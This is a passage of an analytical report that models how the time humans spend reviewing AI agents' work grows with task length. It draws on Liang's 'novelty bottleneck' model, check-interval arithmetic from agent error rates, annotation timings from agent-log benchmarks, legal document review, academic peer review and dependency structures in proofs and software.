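The simplest assumption is that, after setup, a reviewer checks every step once and spends the same time, b, on each. Checking L steps then takes bL, so the growth exponent is exactly one. At two minutes a step, 50 steps take 100 minutes and 5,000 steps take 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks.

Review time still grows linearly if one step takes ten seconds to inspect and the next takes 20 minutes, as long as the average time per step stays the same as tasks get longer. The average rises if hard steps are more common in long tasks.

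The reviewer must also be able to judge each step without rereading the rest of the work. This property, local checkability, fails if judging step 500 means rereading the 499 before it. Later steps then take longer to review, and total review time grows superlinearly. Fatigue can have the same effect by slowing the reviewer down. If a tired reviewer keeps up the pace but misses more errors, review time still grows linearly, but the review becomes less reliable as it goes on.

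Practice makes review time grow more slowly than task length. Suppose the average time per step falls by 10 per cent with every doubling of length, because the reviewer gets used to the agent's habits. Review time then grows as length to the power 0.85, so a task 100 times longer takes only about 50 times as long to check.

Finally, the reviewer has to read to the end. If each step has a 99 per cent probability of being right, a reviewer who rejects the work at the first error reads an average of (1 − 0.99^L)/0.01 steps, or about 10 steps of a 10-step task, 63 of a 100-step task and 100 of a 1,000-step task. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in groups of AI agents, describes an automatic labeller that stops at the first error. If a firm did the same, its review time would level off, but only because it was rejecting nearly all its long tasks, and accepting one would still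 take time in proportion to its length.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* sets out in detail why human effort might grow linearly. It treats a task as E separate decisions and divides the effort into four parts:

H = H_spec + H_verify + H_correct + H_decompose

The four terms represent the effort of specifying what the agent should do, verifying its output, correcting its errors and decomposing the task into pieces it can handle. Only the verification term, H_verify, is review time.

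Specification effort is about νE, where ν is the novelty of the task, the share of decisions in which the agent can't predict what the person wants. For correction, Liang models an agent that drifts off course by a small random amount at each step. After E steps the largest drift is around σ√E, where σ is the typical drift in one step, so keeping the drift within a limit δ requires an intervention about every δ²/σ² steps. If δ is ten times σ, the person has to intervene about every 100 steps, however long the task is. The paper assumes that decomposition effort is proportional to E.

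For verification, it proposes a lower bound:

H_verify ≥ c_v E

The constant c_v is positive and shrinks as the person trusts the agent more. Liang reasons that output grows in proportion to E and that any meaningful check must inspect at least some fraction of it. Whether output grows this way depends on how E measures length. Freivalds's check of a matrix product takes time in proportion to the number of entries in the output, which satisfies the bound if E counts those entries but not if it counts the operations that produced them. Liang also argues that trust can't remove the bound, because learning how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to E. But the reviewer could gain that experience on earlier tasks and would not have to gather it again for each new one.

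The model rests on five assumptions, and the paper considers what would happen if each were false.

| Assumption | What it means | If it is false, according to Liang |
|---|---|---|
| A1: independent decisions | Each decision needs its own small amount of human input | One high-level instruction can settle many decisions, and the exponent could fall slightly below one |
| A2: binary novelty | The agent either can or can't predict what the person wants, and the novel share is constant | Growth stays linear, because every decision still has some chance of needing a person |
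| A3: verification requires inspection | Checking effort grows with the size of the output | Automated tests or formal proofs could make human checking constant |
| A4: intent comes from outside | The person knows at the start what they want | If they discover it along the way, effort grows at least linearly; an agent with its own goals is outside the model |
| A5: no learning within a task | The agent is no better at the end of the task than at the start | Specification effort could grow as slowly as the logarithm of E |

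Under these assumptions every part of the effort is a constant times E, so the total is too. Liang calls this "essentially bookkeeping". The simulated exponents of 0.999 to 1.004 follow from the same bookkeeping, and the effort per decision can be calculated by hand. In one setting, 30 per cent of decisions are novel, and the agent gets 30 per cent of the novel decisions and 95 per cent of the routine ones right. Specifying a novel decision takes 1 unit of effort, fixing an error takes 2 and verifying any decision takes 0.05. The average decision therefore takes 0.84 units, made up of 0.30 for specification, 0.49 for correction and 0.05 (6 per cent of the total) for verification. The simulation gave 0.841.

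Liang also makes the stronger claim that human effort either grows linearly or stays constant, with nothing in between. Effort could grow more slowly than E only if all four coefficients were zero. But this follows only because the model's coefficients do not vary with length. If the share of the output that a reviewer must inspect fell as 1/√E, verification effort would grow as √E. Random sampling and debate, in which a person judges a small part of an argument between two AI systems, are counterexamples because the share a person reads can shrink as the work gets longer.

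According to the paper, this is its prediction most likely to be wrong, and hierarchical tasks and learning within a task are possible exceptions. If checking one design decision in a hierarchical task settles the ten choices below it, the reviewer has a tenth as much to check, but review time still grows linearly with task length. The exponent falls only if each high-level decision settles more choices in longer tasks.

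Learning could have a larger effect on specification. If the chance that a decision is novel falls as 1/t, where t is its position in the task, a 100-decision task contains about five novel decisions and a 10,000-decision task about ten. But the verification term c_v E would remain, so total effort would still grow linearly with task length unless the reviewer could also inspect a shrinking share of the work.

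Even if effort eventually grows linearly with task length, it may grow more slowly at the lengths people work with. One formula in the paper adds a linear term to a logarithmic term for routine effort. At 1 per cent novelty it becomes H = 0.06E + 1.98 log₂E. As the number of decisions (E) rises from 100 to 2,000, effort (H) rises from 19 to 142 units, an average exponent of 0.67, compared with 1 for linear growth.

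The field evidence that Liang cites can't settle how effort grows with task length. It includes a trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools than without them, but that result concerns only the level of effort.

### Checks at regular intervals

A separate argument for linear growth starts from the agent's error rate. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that E steps all succeed is p^E. At 99 per cent per step, 100 steps all succeed only 37 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at or above a target R, a person must check the work at least every k steps, where

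k = ⌊ln R / ln p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For a target of 80 per cent, ln 0.8 / ln 0.99 is 22.2, so a check is due every 22 steps. A 1,000-step task needs 45 checks and a 10,000-step task needs 454.

The number of checks grows linearly with task length, but review time also depends on what each check involves. If the reviewer reads all 22 steps since the last check, they eventually read the whole task, so checking at intervals saves no reading. Inspecting only the current state, for example by running the software, could be much quicker. But if that state gets larger and takes longer to inspect as the task proceeds, review time grows superlinearly with task length.

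The 80 per cent target also applies to each stretch, not to the whole task. Suppose a check catches 95 per cent of faulty stretches, and the agent then repairs them. A 1,000-step task would be error-free about 64 per cent of the time, but a 10,000-step task only 1 per cent. Keeping the chance of an error-free task constant requires more careful checks as tasks get longer, which raises the exponent somewhat above one.

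The arithmetic also assumes that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's data fit a constant risk per minute of human completion time. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its time horizon and would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks 0.32 times that length. METR estimated this ratio at 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. At a ratio of 0.32, an agent with a ten-hour time horizon would need a check after every 3.2 hours' worth of work, or 31 checks in a 100-hour task.

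Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that success rates for leading models fit the curve exp(−(t/s)^w), with w between 0.6 and 0.9, where t is task length and s is a constant. If the risk were constant, w would be 1. If the risk really falls within each task, and a check doesn't reset it, later checks can be further apart and the number of checks grows as L^w. With w at 0.7, a task 100 times longer needs 25 times as many checks. Liang rules out this kind of intermediate growth.

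The same curve could arise if the risk is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others. The number of checks would then still grow linearly for any one task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the two explanations can be told apart by running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks, but not from time-horizon curves.

### What a better agent changes

Under the interval formula, a more reliable agent can take more steps between checks, which lowers the coefficient but not the exponent. Raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step extends the interval from 22 steps to 223. A 10,000-step task then needs 44 checks instead of 454, but a task ten times longer still needs about ten times as many. By Liang's formula, each tenfold cut in the error rate makes checks about ten times less frequent, although the paper says their frequency falls only logarithmically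 as agents improve.

This linear growth may not show in records that span several generations of agents. Suppose a firm's tasks grow from 1,000 steps to 10,000 while its agents' reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent. The number of checks falls from 45 to 44, so the exponent relating checks to task length appears to be about zero, although it is one for either agent alone.

An exponent below one requires dropping one of the assumptions. With sampling, the reviewer no longer looks at every step. Automated tests and machine-checked proofs drop A3 because a computer does the inspection, though a person still has to check that the tests cover the right requirements. Debate also drops A3, because the AI systems direct the reviewer to a small part of the work. Reviewing only the main decisions in a hierarchy drops A1. A reviewer who stops when further checking is no longer worthwhile drops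 the fixed assurance target. If reviewers get faster with practice, c_v is no longer constant. None of the five assumptions directly states that c_v is constant, since A5 concerns only the agent's learning.

### Measured times per step

Researchers who label the steps of AI systems' work by hand, usually to build test sets, provide some evidence on the time per step. Their labeling resembles a very thorough review. For *VisualPRM* (2025), 13 people spent three days marking 26,950 steps in solutions to problems with images. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded AI-written solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) timed specialists who looked for errors in logs of agents searching the web or fixing software.

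Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* that three experts spent 84.3 hours finding the decisive error in 184 logs. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the median length of those logs is 10 steps for agent systems designed by an algorithm and 32.5 steps for those designed by people.

| Source | Work | Steps per item | Minutes per item | Minutes per step |
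|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VisualPRM* | Problems with images | 9.4 | 6.5 (assuming 8-hour days) | 0.7 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Software fixes | 32.6 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed runs by groups of agents | 10 or 32.5 (medians) | 27.5 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Web searches | 8.3 | 30 | 3.6 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Olympiad mathematics | 9.3 | 90 | 9.7 |

The items in the first and last rows have almost the same number of steps, but the olympiad solutions took 14 times as long to review. Further rounds of review added 63 minutes per solution. Differences of this size between kinds of work could easily hide the effect of length in a pooled dataset.

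The software and search logs from Deshpande and colleagues allow a rough test of the linear model. The software logs had nearly four times as many steps on average but took only a third longer to review, which implies that review time grows as the number of steps to the power 0.21. A setup time of 27 minutes plus 25 seconds per step would fit both averages, but so would a time per step that falls with length. The two kinds of work also differ, and the step counts are doubtful. The paper gives 1,010 steps for 31 software logs, but only 444 for the 30 that its reviewers re-examined. The re-examined software logs averaged 15 steps and the re-examined search logs 21, which would make the exponent negative.

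Steps can also differ greatly in how much work they contain. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge errors that AI models had flagged in agents' logs. A customer-service log took about 20 minutes and a data-science log about 30, although the data-science logs typically had fewer steps, each with more text. That is roughly 4 minutes per flagged error for customer service and 9 for data science. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) note that steps can contain other steps, so researchers have to decide which level to count.

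In some of these projects, steps could not always be checked locally. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had people mark errors in 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps, and they agreed only moderately on which steps contained one. To label an error as persistent, they had to cite a later step that still relied on it, so they could not finish labelling a step on first reading. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had 22 graduate students read complete logs to find where each failure began. When two students labelled the same log, they chose the same step 40 per cent of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38 per cent of the time. Tracing a failure to its origin is harder than spotting a wrong step, so an ordinary review may depend less on the surrounding steps.

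Labelling rules and working methods can also make some steps quicker to check than others. Pandit and colleagues told graders to mark a step wrong if it relied on an earlier wrong step, even if its own logic was sound, so steps after an error might need only a glance. For *CodeTracer* (2026), each person labelled all 15 runs of a task by different AI systems. They could apply what they learned from one run to the next, which someone reviewing a single run could not do.

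Long logs are scarce in such data because they take so much effort to label. Zhang and colleagues used only 30 of one system's runs on a set of research questions because its long logs were so complex to label. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps, judged labelling by hand alone too expensive and used an AI model to draft the labels. Two people then reviewed each complete run. Drafts like these may reduce the time per step, but review time stays proportional to length if people still read everything. At 1.2 minutes a step, two full readings of 63,000 steps would take about 2,500 hours, or about 1,250 if drafts halved the time per step.

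## Measured reading rates in legal document review and manuscript peer review

Lawyers have recorded review times on a much larger scale than AI researchers have, for work in which each step is a separate document. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant files from the other, a procedure called discovery. Before a company hands over its emails, reviewers decide which are responsive (covered by the request) and which the company may withhold, such as confidential messages to its lawyers. Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a research institute, gathered cost data on 57 cases from eight very large companies for *Where the Money Goes* (2012). Review typically made up 73 per cent of the cost of producing electronic documents.

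### Documents per hour

Pace and Zakaras report that the highest claimed rate for reviewers working without software aids is about 100 documents an hour. At that rate, a reviewer has 36 seconds per document, in which a trained speed reader could skim about 600 words and understand half of them. The rate is an upper limit that was not measured in the 57 cases.

Recorded rates are lower. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs to test search methods, had a legal track in which volunteers judged documents against mock requests. In 2008 the volunteers, mostly law students, reported spending 631 hours on 13,543 scanned documents, or 21.5 documents an hour. This was similar to the rates of 25 in 2006 and 20 in 2007.

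Two newer studies from Onit, a legal software vendor, compared AI models with people. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) had reviewers check ten procurement contracts against a list of standard terms. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers to record how long they spent on each of 50 legal invoices, which had 492 lines in total.

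The fastest rates appear in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). They come from a University of Waterloo team, including Cormack, that judged emails from the energy company Enron for TREC's 2009 legal track. Team members spent about 22 seconds on each document while searching for relevant ones. They later spent about 3 seconds on each, when software ranked the documents and showed them as plain text, and a single keystroke recorded each decision.

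| Material | Reviewers | Time per item | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contracts (Martin and colleagues) | Outsourced reviewers | 201 minutes | 0.3 |
| Procurement contracts (Martin and colleagues) | Junior lawyers | 56 minutes | 1.1 |
| Legal invoices (Whitehouse and colleagues) | Lawyers | 3.2 to 5.3 minutes | 11 to 19 |
| Scanned documents (TREC 2008) | Mostly law students | 2.8 minutes | 21.5 |
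| Emails found by searching (Grossman and Cormack) | Waterloo team | 22 seconds | 164 |
| Emails ranked by software (Grossman and Cormack) | Waterloo team | 3 seconds | 1,200 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 4,000, largely because "document" can mean a two-line email or a whole contract. The number of questions reviewers must answer about each document also matters. The Waterloo team only had to decide whether an email was relevant, while the contract reviewers had to compare each contract with a series of standards and locate the clauses behind each answer. The lawyers reviewing invoices spent only 20 to 32 seconds a line, but the invoices averaged about ten lines each, which makes the rate per document look slow.

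Reviewers also differ on identical material. The outsourced reviewers took 3.6 times as long as the junior lawyers over the same ten contracts.

### Why separate documents come close to linear growth

A collection of emails suits the linear model because a reviewer can usually judge one without rereading the others. The request stays the same, so the reviewer has to learn it only once. If that takes two hours and each document takes 2.8 minutes, 1,000 documents take 49 hours and 10,000 take 469, which gives an average growth exponent of 0.98. Lawyers also estimate review time in proportion to the number of documents. In a Virginia case, one side told the court that its files could easily hold more than two million documents and that reading them would take 20,000 hours, a rate of 100 documents an hour.

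A contract is different because its clauses rely on shared definitions. When Martin and colleagues tested AI models that could not take in a whole contract at once, they had to split the text and include the definitions, the background and the list of standards with each piece. A person who reviewed the pieces separately would need much the same material for each one.

The average time per document may change as a collection grows, because relevant documents can take longer to review and their share of the collection may change. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, note that a reviewer may dismiss an irrelevant email from its subject line, while a relevant one may need a full reading and a decision about privilege. They found little published data on the difference. If a relevant document takes three minutes and an irrelevant one takes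 half a minute, a collection of 10,000 documents with 1,000 relevant ones would take 125 hours to review. If a broader search brought in 100,000 documents, but only 2,000 relevant ones, the review would take 917 hours. Review time would grow 7.3-fold for a tenfold increase in length, which gives an exponent of 0.87.

Practice can lower the exponent as well. Carterette and colleagues (2009) varied how many documents people judged for each search topic. The median time per document, as reported in *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017), was 15 seconds with eight documents per topic, 15 with 32, and 9 with 128. Multiplying the medians by the number of documents gives about 2 minutes for eight and 19 minutes for 128, an average exponent of 0.82. The time per document fell only after 32 documents, and it can't keep falling forever; the 2017 paper assumes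 that it levels off at 9 seconds. The times don't show whether people were learning the topic or just becoming less careful.

Software can also speed up review by collecting near-identical files, sorting documents by subject or joining emails into conversations. Vendors claimed rates of 200 to 500 documents an hour with such tools. Pace and Zakaras doubted that these rates were realistic for most large cases, because a person still has to read the documents unless one decision can cover dozens or hundreds at a time. When one decision can cover a whole group, the number of groups is the right measure of length. If duplicates account for most of a collection's growth, hours will rise much more slowly than the document count.

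### Longer documents

Adding documents to a collection and adding pages to a document are different ways for a task to grow. For the second, there is at least one measured slope. Smucker and Clarke (2012) ran a user study in which people judged whether documents were relevant to a search. As *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reports, they estimated the time for a document of l words, in seconds, as

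T = 0.018l + 7.8

In this model, review time is a fixed 7.8 seconds for making the decision plus 0.018 seconds for each word. The two parts are equal at 433 words.

The word rate works out at about 3,300 words a minute. Marc Brysbaert's review of 190 studies, *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. People in the user study must therefore have skipped most of the text in longer documents.

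| Words | Time to judge relevance | Local exponent | Time to read at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.19 | 25 seconds |
| 1,000 | 26 seconds | 0.70 | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3 minutes | 0.96 | 42 minutes |

For short documents, the time needed to judge relevance grows much less than proportionally with length, because deciding takes longer than skimming. The document length in the bottom row is probably well beyond those on which Smucker and Clarke based their formula. Someone judging a 10,000-word report might stop at the first relevant paragraph, so review time could grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

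*Hear Me Out* (2023) found even weaker growth among crowd workers who judged short passages. Workers who read the passages took slightly longer on longer ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Workers who listened to the same passages took significantly longer as length increased, probably because people can skim a page but not a recording. Review time therefore depends on how much of the document the reviewer must take in to answer the question. A reviewer can skip text when deciding whether an email is about football, but not when checking that every figure in a report is correct.

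Data from large reviews may also leave out the longest documents. TREC's volunteers could skip documents of more than 300 pages, and skipped documents add nothing to the recorded hours. A slope estimated from such records would be weak evidence of how review time grows at the lengths that matter most to a forecast.

### How much reviewers miss

Documents per hour is a less useful measure because reviewers don't all read to the same standard. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) had seven teams review the same 28,000 documents, which formed about 12,000 families of related files. All seven teams agreed on only 43 per cent of the families, including 9 per cent that they all marked as responsive. Pace and Zakaras note that one team marked 23 per cent of the families as responsive and another marked 54 per cent, although all the teams had similar training and the same instructions.

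Grossman and Cormack estimated what share of the responsive documents human reviewers would have found if they had read the whole Enron collection. This share, known as recall, ranged from 25 to 80 per cent across five requests. The researchers then looked at 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed, and judged 65 per cent of the misses to be plain errors and only 4 per cent to be debatable. For a request about document destruction, for instance, a reviewer had passed over an email whose author planned to be shredding until 11 in the morning.

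Invoice reviewers also did poorly. The best human group in the study by Whitehouse and colleagues had an F-score of 43 per cent on individual lines. The F-score combines the share of bad lines found with the share of flagged lines that were bad. Onit has a commercial interest in low human scores, but Grossman and Cormack's results also show reviewers performing poorly. A rate of 100 documents or 15 invoices an hour doesn't correspond to any known assurance target.

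Reviewers may also miss a larger share of responsive documents as collections grow. Grossman and Cormack's human reviewers read samples in which responsive documents were more common than in the whole collection. The researchers suspect that recall would have been even lower in a full review, because tired or bored people overlook rare items. If responsive documents become rarer in bigger collections, reviewers would have to read more slowly to keep recall constant, and review time would grow faster than the collection.

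### Technology-assisted review

In technology-assisted review, people read only part of the collection. They first mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant. A program learns from those decisions and scores the rest. People then read the highest-scoring documents, and the program learns from the new decisions. This repeats until the team believes it has found enough relevant documents.

The Waterloo team used this method on a collection of 836,165 emails and attachments. For each of its four requests, it read an average of 14,396 documents in about 30 hours. Reading the whole collection at 100 documents an hour would have taken about 8,400 hours per request. The team read about one document in 58, and spent about a fifth as long on each document as it would have at that rate. The software's simple display partly explains the faster reading, so only part of the time saved came from reading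 fewer documents.

Grossman and Cormack compared Waterloo's four reviews, plus one by the search company H5, with ordinary human review of the same requests. Average recall was 77 per cent with the technology and 59 per cent without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Precision, the share of documents marked responsive that really were, was clearly higher with the technology, at 85 per cent against 32 per cent. The researchers chose these two teams out of 11 because they expected them to do best, so the results show what the method can do in skilled hands and may not hold for a typical firm.

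In such reviews, human hours need not grow with the size of the collection. H5 read 7,992 documents from a collection of 6.9 million for a TREC request in 2008, and 20,000 from a collection of 836,165 for a different request in 2009. It read fewer documents from the larger collection, so the average exponent relating documents read to collection size is −0.43. This exponent is not a reliable basis for forecasts, because the requests differed and so did recall, which was 62 per cent in 2008 and 76 per cent in 2009. But the comparison does show how little collection size may matter.

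The number of relevant documents is a better measure of length than the size of the collection. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, report that the number of documents people must label to achieve high recall tends to be proportional to the number of relevant ones. If a company adds a million emails about other business, the reading should barely increase. If it adds a million with the same share of relevant emails as before, the reading grows in proportion to the collection, so the exponent against collection size is again one and the technology has reduced only the coefficient.

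If a collection has R relevant documents and the recall target is a share g of them, the team must find at least gR documents. With 10,000 relevant documents and a target of 80 per cent, that is 8,000. When a person has to look at every document before the company hands it over, reviewers must read at least this many however well the documents are ranked, and the minimum grows linearly with R.

Yang and colleagues count what the team reads on top of that minimum. Suppose it trains the program on t batches of b documents each and then reads down the final ranking until it reaches the target. The total is

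bt + ρ

where ρ is the number of documents it reads from the final ranking. More training costs more reading at the start but usually improves the ranking, so ρ falls. In one of their simulations, with batches of 200 news stories and a recall target of 80 per cent, the smallest total came after 20 batches, or 4,000 documents, with almost nothing left to read afterwards.

The cheapest review plan can require more reading. Senior lawyers may do the training because each of their decisions affects many other documents, while contract lawyers review the rest for much less. When training documents cost ten times as much to review as later ones, stopping training after nine batches was cheapest. It meant reading more documents than stopping after 20, but the total cost was 41 per cent lower. An exponent based on legal bills could therefore differ from one based on hours, even for the same reviews.

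Cormack and Grossman also describe a version of their method in which human labelling grows only as the logarithm of the collection size. Going from 100,000 documents to 10 million would then increase the labelling by 40 per cent, an average exponent of 0.07. But the labelling only trains a program to classify the rest. If someone must still read every relevant document, for example to look for privileged letters, reading time grows linearly.

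These legal studies come closer than any other timings here to holding assurance fixed, because they use recall targets. However, Yang and colleagues report simulated costs rather than recorded hours. The TREC teams actually read documents, but they tried to balance recall against precision rather than reach a set level of either.

### Hours per manuscript

Academic referees have a harder job than deciding whether a document is relevant, because they must judge whether a paper's methods support its conclusions, whether the result is new and whether the journal should publish it. *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), a report by Publons, a company that kept records of researchers' reviewing, gives a median review time of five hours, based on a survey of more than 11,000 researchers. Reading a 10,000-word manuscript once at Brysbaert's average speed takes 42 minutes, about a seventh of that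 time.

Referees could spend the rest of the time rereading, working through calculations, looking up earlier papers and writing the report. The time needed for a longer manuscript depends on how much of this work grows with length. Suppose a referee spends five hours on a 10,000-word manuscript, with one hour on work that grows in proportion to length and four on work that doesn't grow, such as writing the report. A 20,000-word manuscript would then take six hours. If all five hours grew with length, it would take ten. The local exponent at 10,000 words is 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. A median of five hours is consistent with both.

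Estimates of the total burden of peer review don't show how review time grows with manuscript length. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, calculated that researchers spent more than 100 million hours reviewing in 2020. They multiplied an estimated number of reviews by six hours each, regardless of manuscript length.

Journal records usually show when a referee received a paper and when the report came back. Daniel Hamermesh's *Facts and Myths about Refereeing* (1994) used such data to study how quickly referees for economics journals responded. A referee who keeps a paper for three months may have worked on it for one afternoon, so these dates give elapsed time, not time spent reviewing.

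*What makes a good reviewer and a good review for a general medical journal?* (Black et al., 1998) compared the time referees spent on reviews for the *British Medical Journal* with the quality of their reports. Quality rose with time spent up to about three hours, but not beyond. Longer reviews may still have been useful, because referees chose how long to spend and may have given more time to papers that were harder to judge. A six-hour review of a difficult paper could score no better than a three-hour review of an easy one, even if the extra three hours improved it. The ratings also measured the quality of the reports, not the share of a paper's errors that referees caught.

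### Refereeing the Kepler proof

The proof of the Kepler conjecture is an extreme example of a long argument whose parts depend on each other. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs, data and results.

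The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed an unusually large panel of 12 referees to review Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal published the theoretical part of the proof in 2005. Hales had meanwhile started writing the whole argument in a form that a computer could check step by step, and he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

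At 400 words a page, the text alone would take about seven hours to read once. The four years are elapsed time, so comparing them with seven hours exaggerates the growth in active work. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 12 referees spent 50 hours on the proof, and that an ordinary 10,000-word paper has two referees who spend five hours each. The proof is ten times as long and takes each referee ten times as many hours, which gives an exponent of 1. But total review time rises from 10 hours to 600, which gives an exponent of 1.8. Adding referees can therefore make total review time grow faster than length, even when each referee's hours grow in proportion to length.

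Even that total would understate the time needed for a complete check, because the referees stopped before they had verified the calculations. The proof's 250 pages also depend on one another, whereas misjudging one of 250 emails in a legal review does not affect the decisions about the others. An error in an early lemma could invalidate every later result that relies on it, and someone would have to check those results again.

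## Dependencies between steps and checks that must be redone

Someone who referees a late result in a long proof also has to look back at the earlier lemmas it uses. This extra reading can push the growth exponent above one. Suppose a reviewer takes b minutes to check a step and r minutes to reread each earlier step on which it rests. If step i rests directly on dᵢ earlier steps, the review time for L steps is

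T = bL + r(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_L)

The first term is the linear model, with constant review time per step. The second depends on how dᵢ, the number of dependencies at step i, changes over the task. If dᵢ stays the same, rereading also grows linearly. If dᵢ grows as i^q, total rereading grows as L^(1+q), so q = 0.5 gives an exponent of 1.5 on long tasks. The exponent in this model cannot stay above two, because a step can't depend on more steps than came before it.

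### Four dependency structures

Each balance in a ledger depends on the previous balance and a new transaction, however long the ledger is. Suppose that each step of a task similarly depends on a fixed number of earlier items, say three (for the first few steps, these are items in the brief), and that checking a step and rereading an item each take one minute. Reviewing each step then takes four minutes, so reviewing 20 steps takes 80 minutes and reviewing 200 steps takes 800.

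In other work, the number of earlier steps that must be rechecked grows with the length of the task. In a large design document, for example, each new decision may have to be consistent with a fixed share of all the earlier ones. If that share is 30 per cent, step i requires 0.3(i − 1) rereadings, and L steps require 0.3 × L(L − 1)/2 in total, which is 57 for 20 steps and 5,970 for 200. If checking each new step takes a minute and each rereading takes another, review time rises from 77 minutes to 6,170, or about 80-fold.

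Some reviews require comparing every pair of items, for example when any two clauses of a contract might contradict each other. L items form L(L − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 clauses need 190 comparisons and 200 clauses need 19,900. Fewer comparisons are sometimes enough. To check whether any of 200 bookings for a room overlap, the reviewer can sort them by starting time and compare each with the next, which takes 199 comparisons.

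A reviewer may read a function on its own, again as part of its file, and again as part of a larger component. If each module joins two smaller ones, a task of L steps has about log₂ L levels, so reading every step once at each level takes about L log₂ L readings. Near a given L, this total grows roughly as L raised to the power 1 + 1/ln L, an exponent that falls from 1.33 at 20 steps to 1.19 at 200. If at each higher level the reviewer instead read a summary one-tenth as long as the text below it, the total would stay below about 1.11L and grow linearly.

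| Dependency structure | 20 steps (minutes) | 200 steps (minutes) | Increase | Average exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier items per step | 80 | 800 | 10-fold | 1.00 |
| Modules reread at every level | 86 | 1,529 | 18-fold | 1.25 |
| 30 per cent of all earlier steps | 77 | 6,170 | 80-fold | 1.90 |
| Every pair compared | 190 | 19,900 | 105-fold | 2.02 |

At 20 steps, three of the four structures take nearly the same time to review. At 200 steps, the task with three dependencies per step takes 13 hours and the one with a 30 per cent share takes 103 hours. A firm that has only reviewed short tasks could easily have the second kind of work without knowing it.

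How soon the quadratic term matters depends on how quickly the reviewer can reread. If each step rests on a share s of the earlier ones, total rereading time equals total checking time when L = 1 + 2b/(rs), which is about eight steps in the example. If rereading a step takes a tenth as long as checking it, the figure rises to 68 steps, and it is higher still for reviewers who remember what they read. Review time can therefore grow almost linearly at first, before rereading takes up most of it.

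### When an error comes to light late

A task can have few direct dependencies and many indirect ones. If each step uses only the result of the step before, the reviewer never has to look back more than one step, and the time for a first reading grows linearly with the number of steps. But all the later steps still depend on step 1, so a reviewer who finds an error there late may have to redo the whole review, as with an early lemma in the Kepler proof.

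Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error that the first check misses, and that the reviewer finds these errors one at a time at the end, rechecking every later step after each one. For a task of L steps, the expected number of rechecks is 0.01 × L(L − 1)/2, which is about two for 20 steps, 199 for 200 steps and 19,990 for 2,000 steps. Including the first check of each step, the total number of checks grows on average as length to the power 1.26 between 20 and 200 steps, and to the power 1.74 between 200 and 2,000.

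If the reviewer finds all the errors together, they can wait for the agent to fix them and then make one more pass. If the fixes add no new errors, total review time is at most twice that of the first reading, so it still grows linearly with task length. The reviewer can also stop rechecking early when a correction doesn't change the next result, such as when someone fixes a misprinted figure but the later calculations already used the correct value.

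### How far dependencies reach in software

A slice of a program is all the parts that could affect a value at a chosen point, directly or through other parts. Binkley, Gold and Harman computed every slice of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines for *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007). With their most precise method, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Slices were 50 per cent larger when the method ignored which part of the program had called a function, and 33 per cent larger when it worked with whole functions instead of single statements.

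The same figure is also roughly the share of a program that a correction could affect. Averaged over a whole program, the share of lines that can affect a given line equals the share that a given line can affect, because both averages count the same dependent pairs. If the share stays near a third as programs grow, ten corrections to a 1,000-line program could require about 3,300 line rechecks, and 100 corrections to a 10,000-line program about 330,000. Rechecking would then grow quadratically with program length, as long as the number of corrections grows in proportion to length.

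An average over 43 programs does not show that the share stays constant as a program grows. These slices also include anything that could matter in some possible run, so they overstate what matters in practice. They are a poor guide to the first reading because a reviewer who trusts the lines already checked only has to look at direct dependencies.

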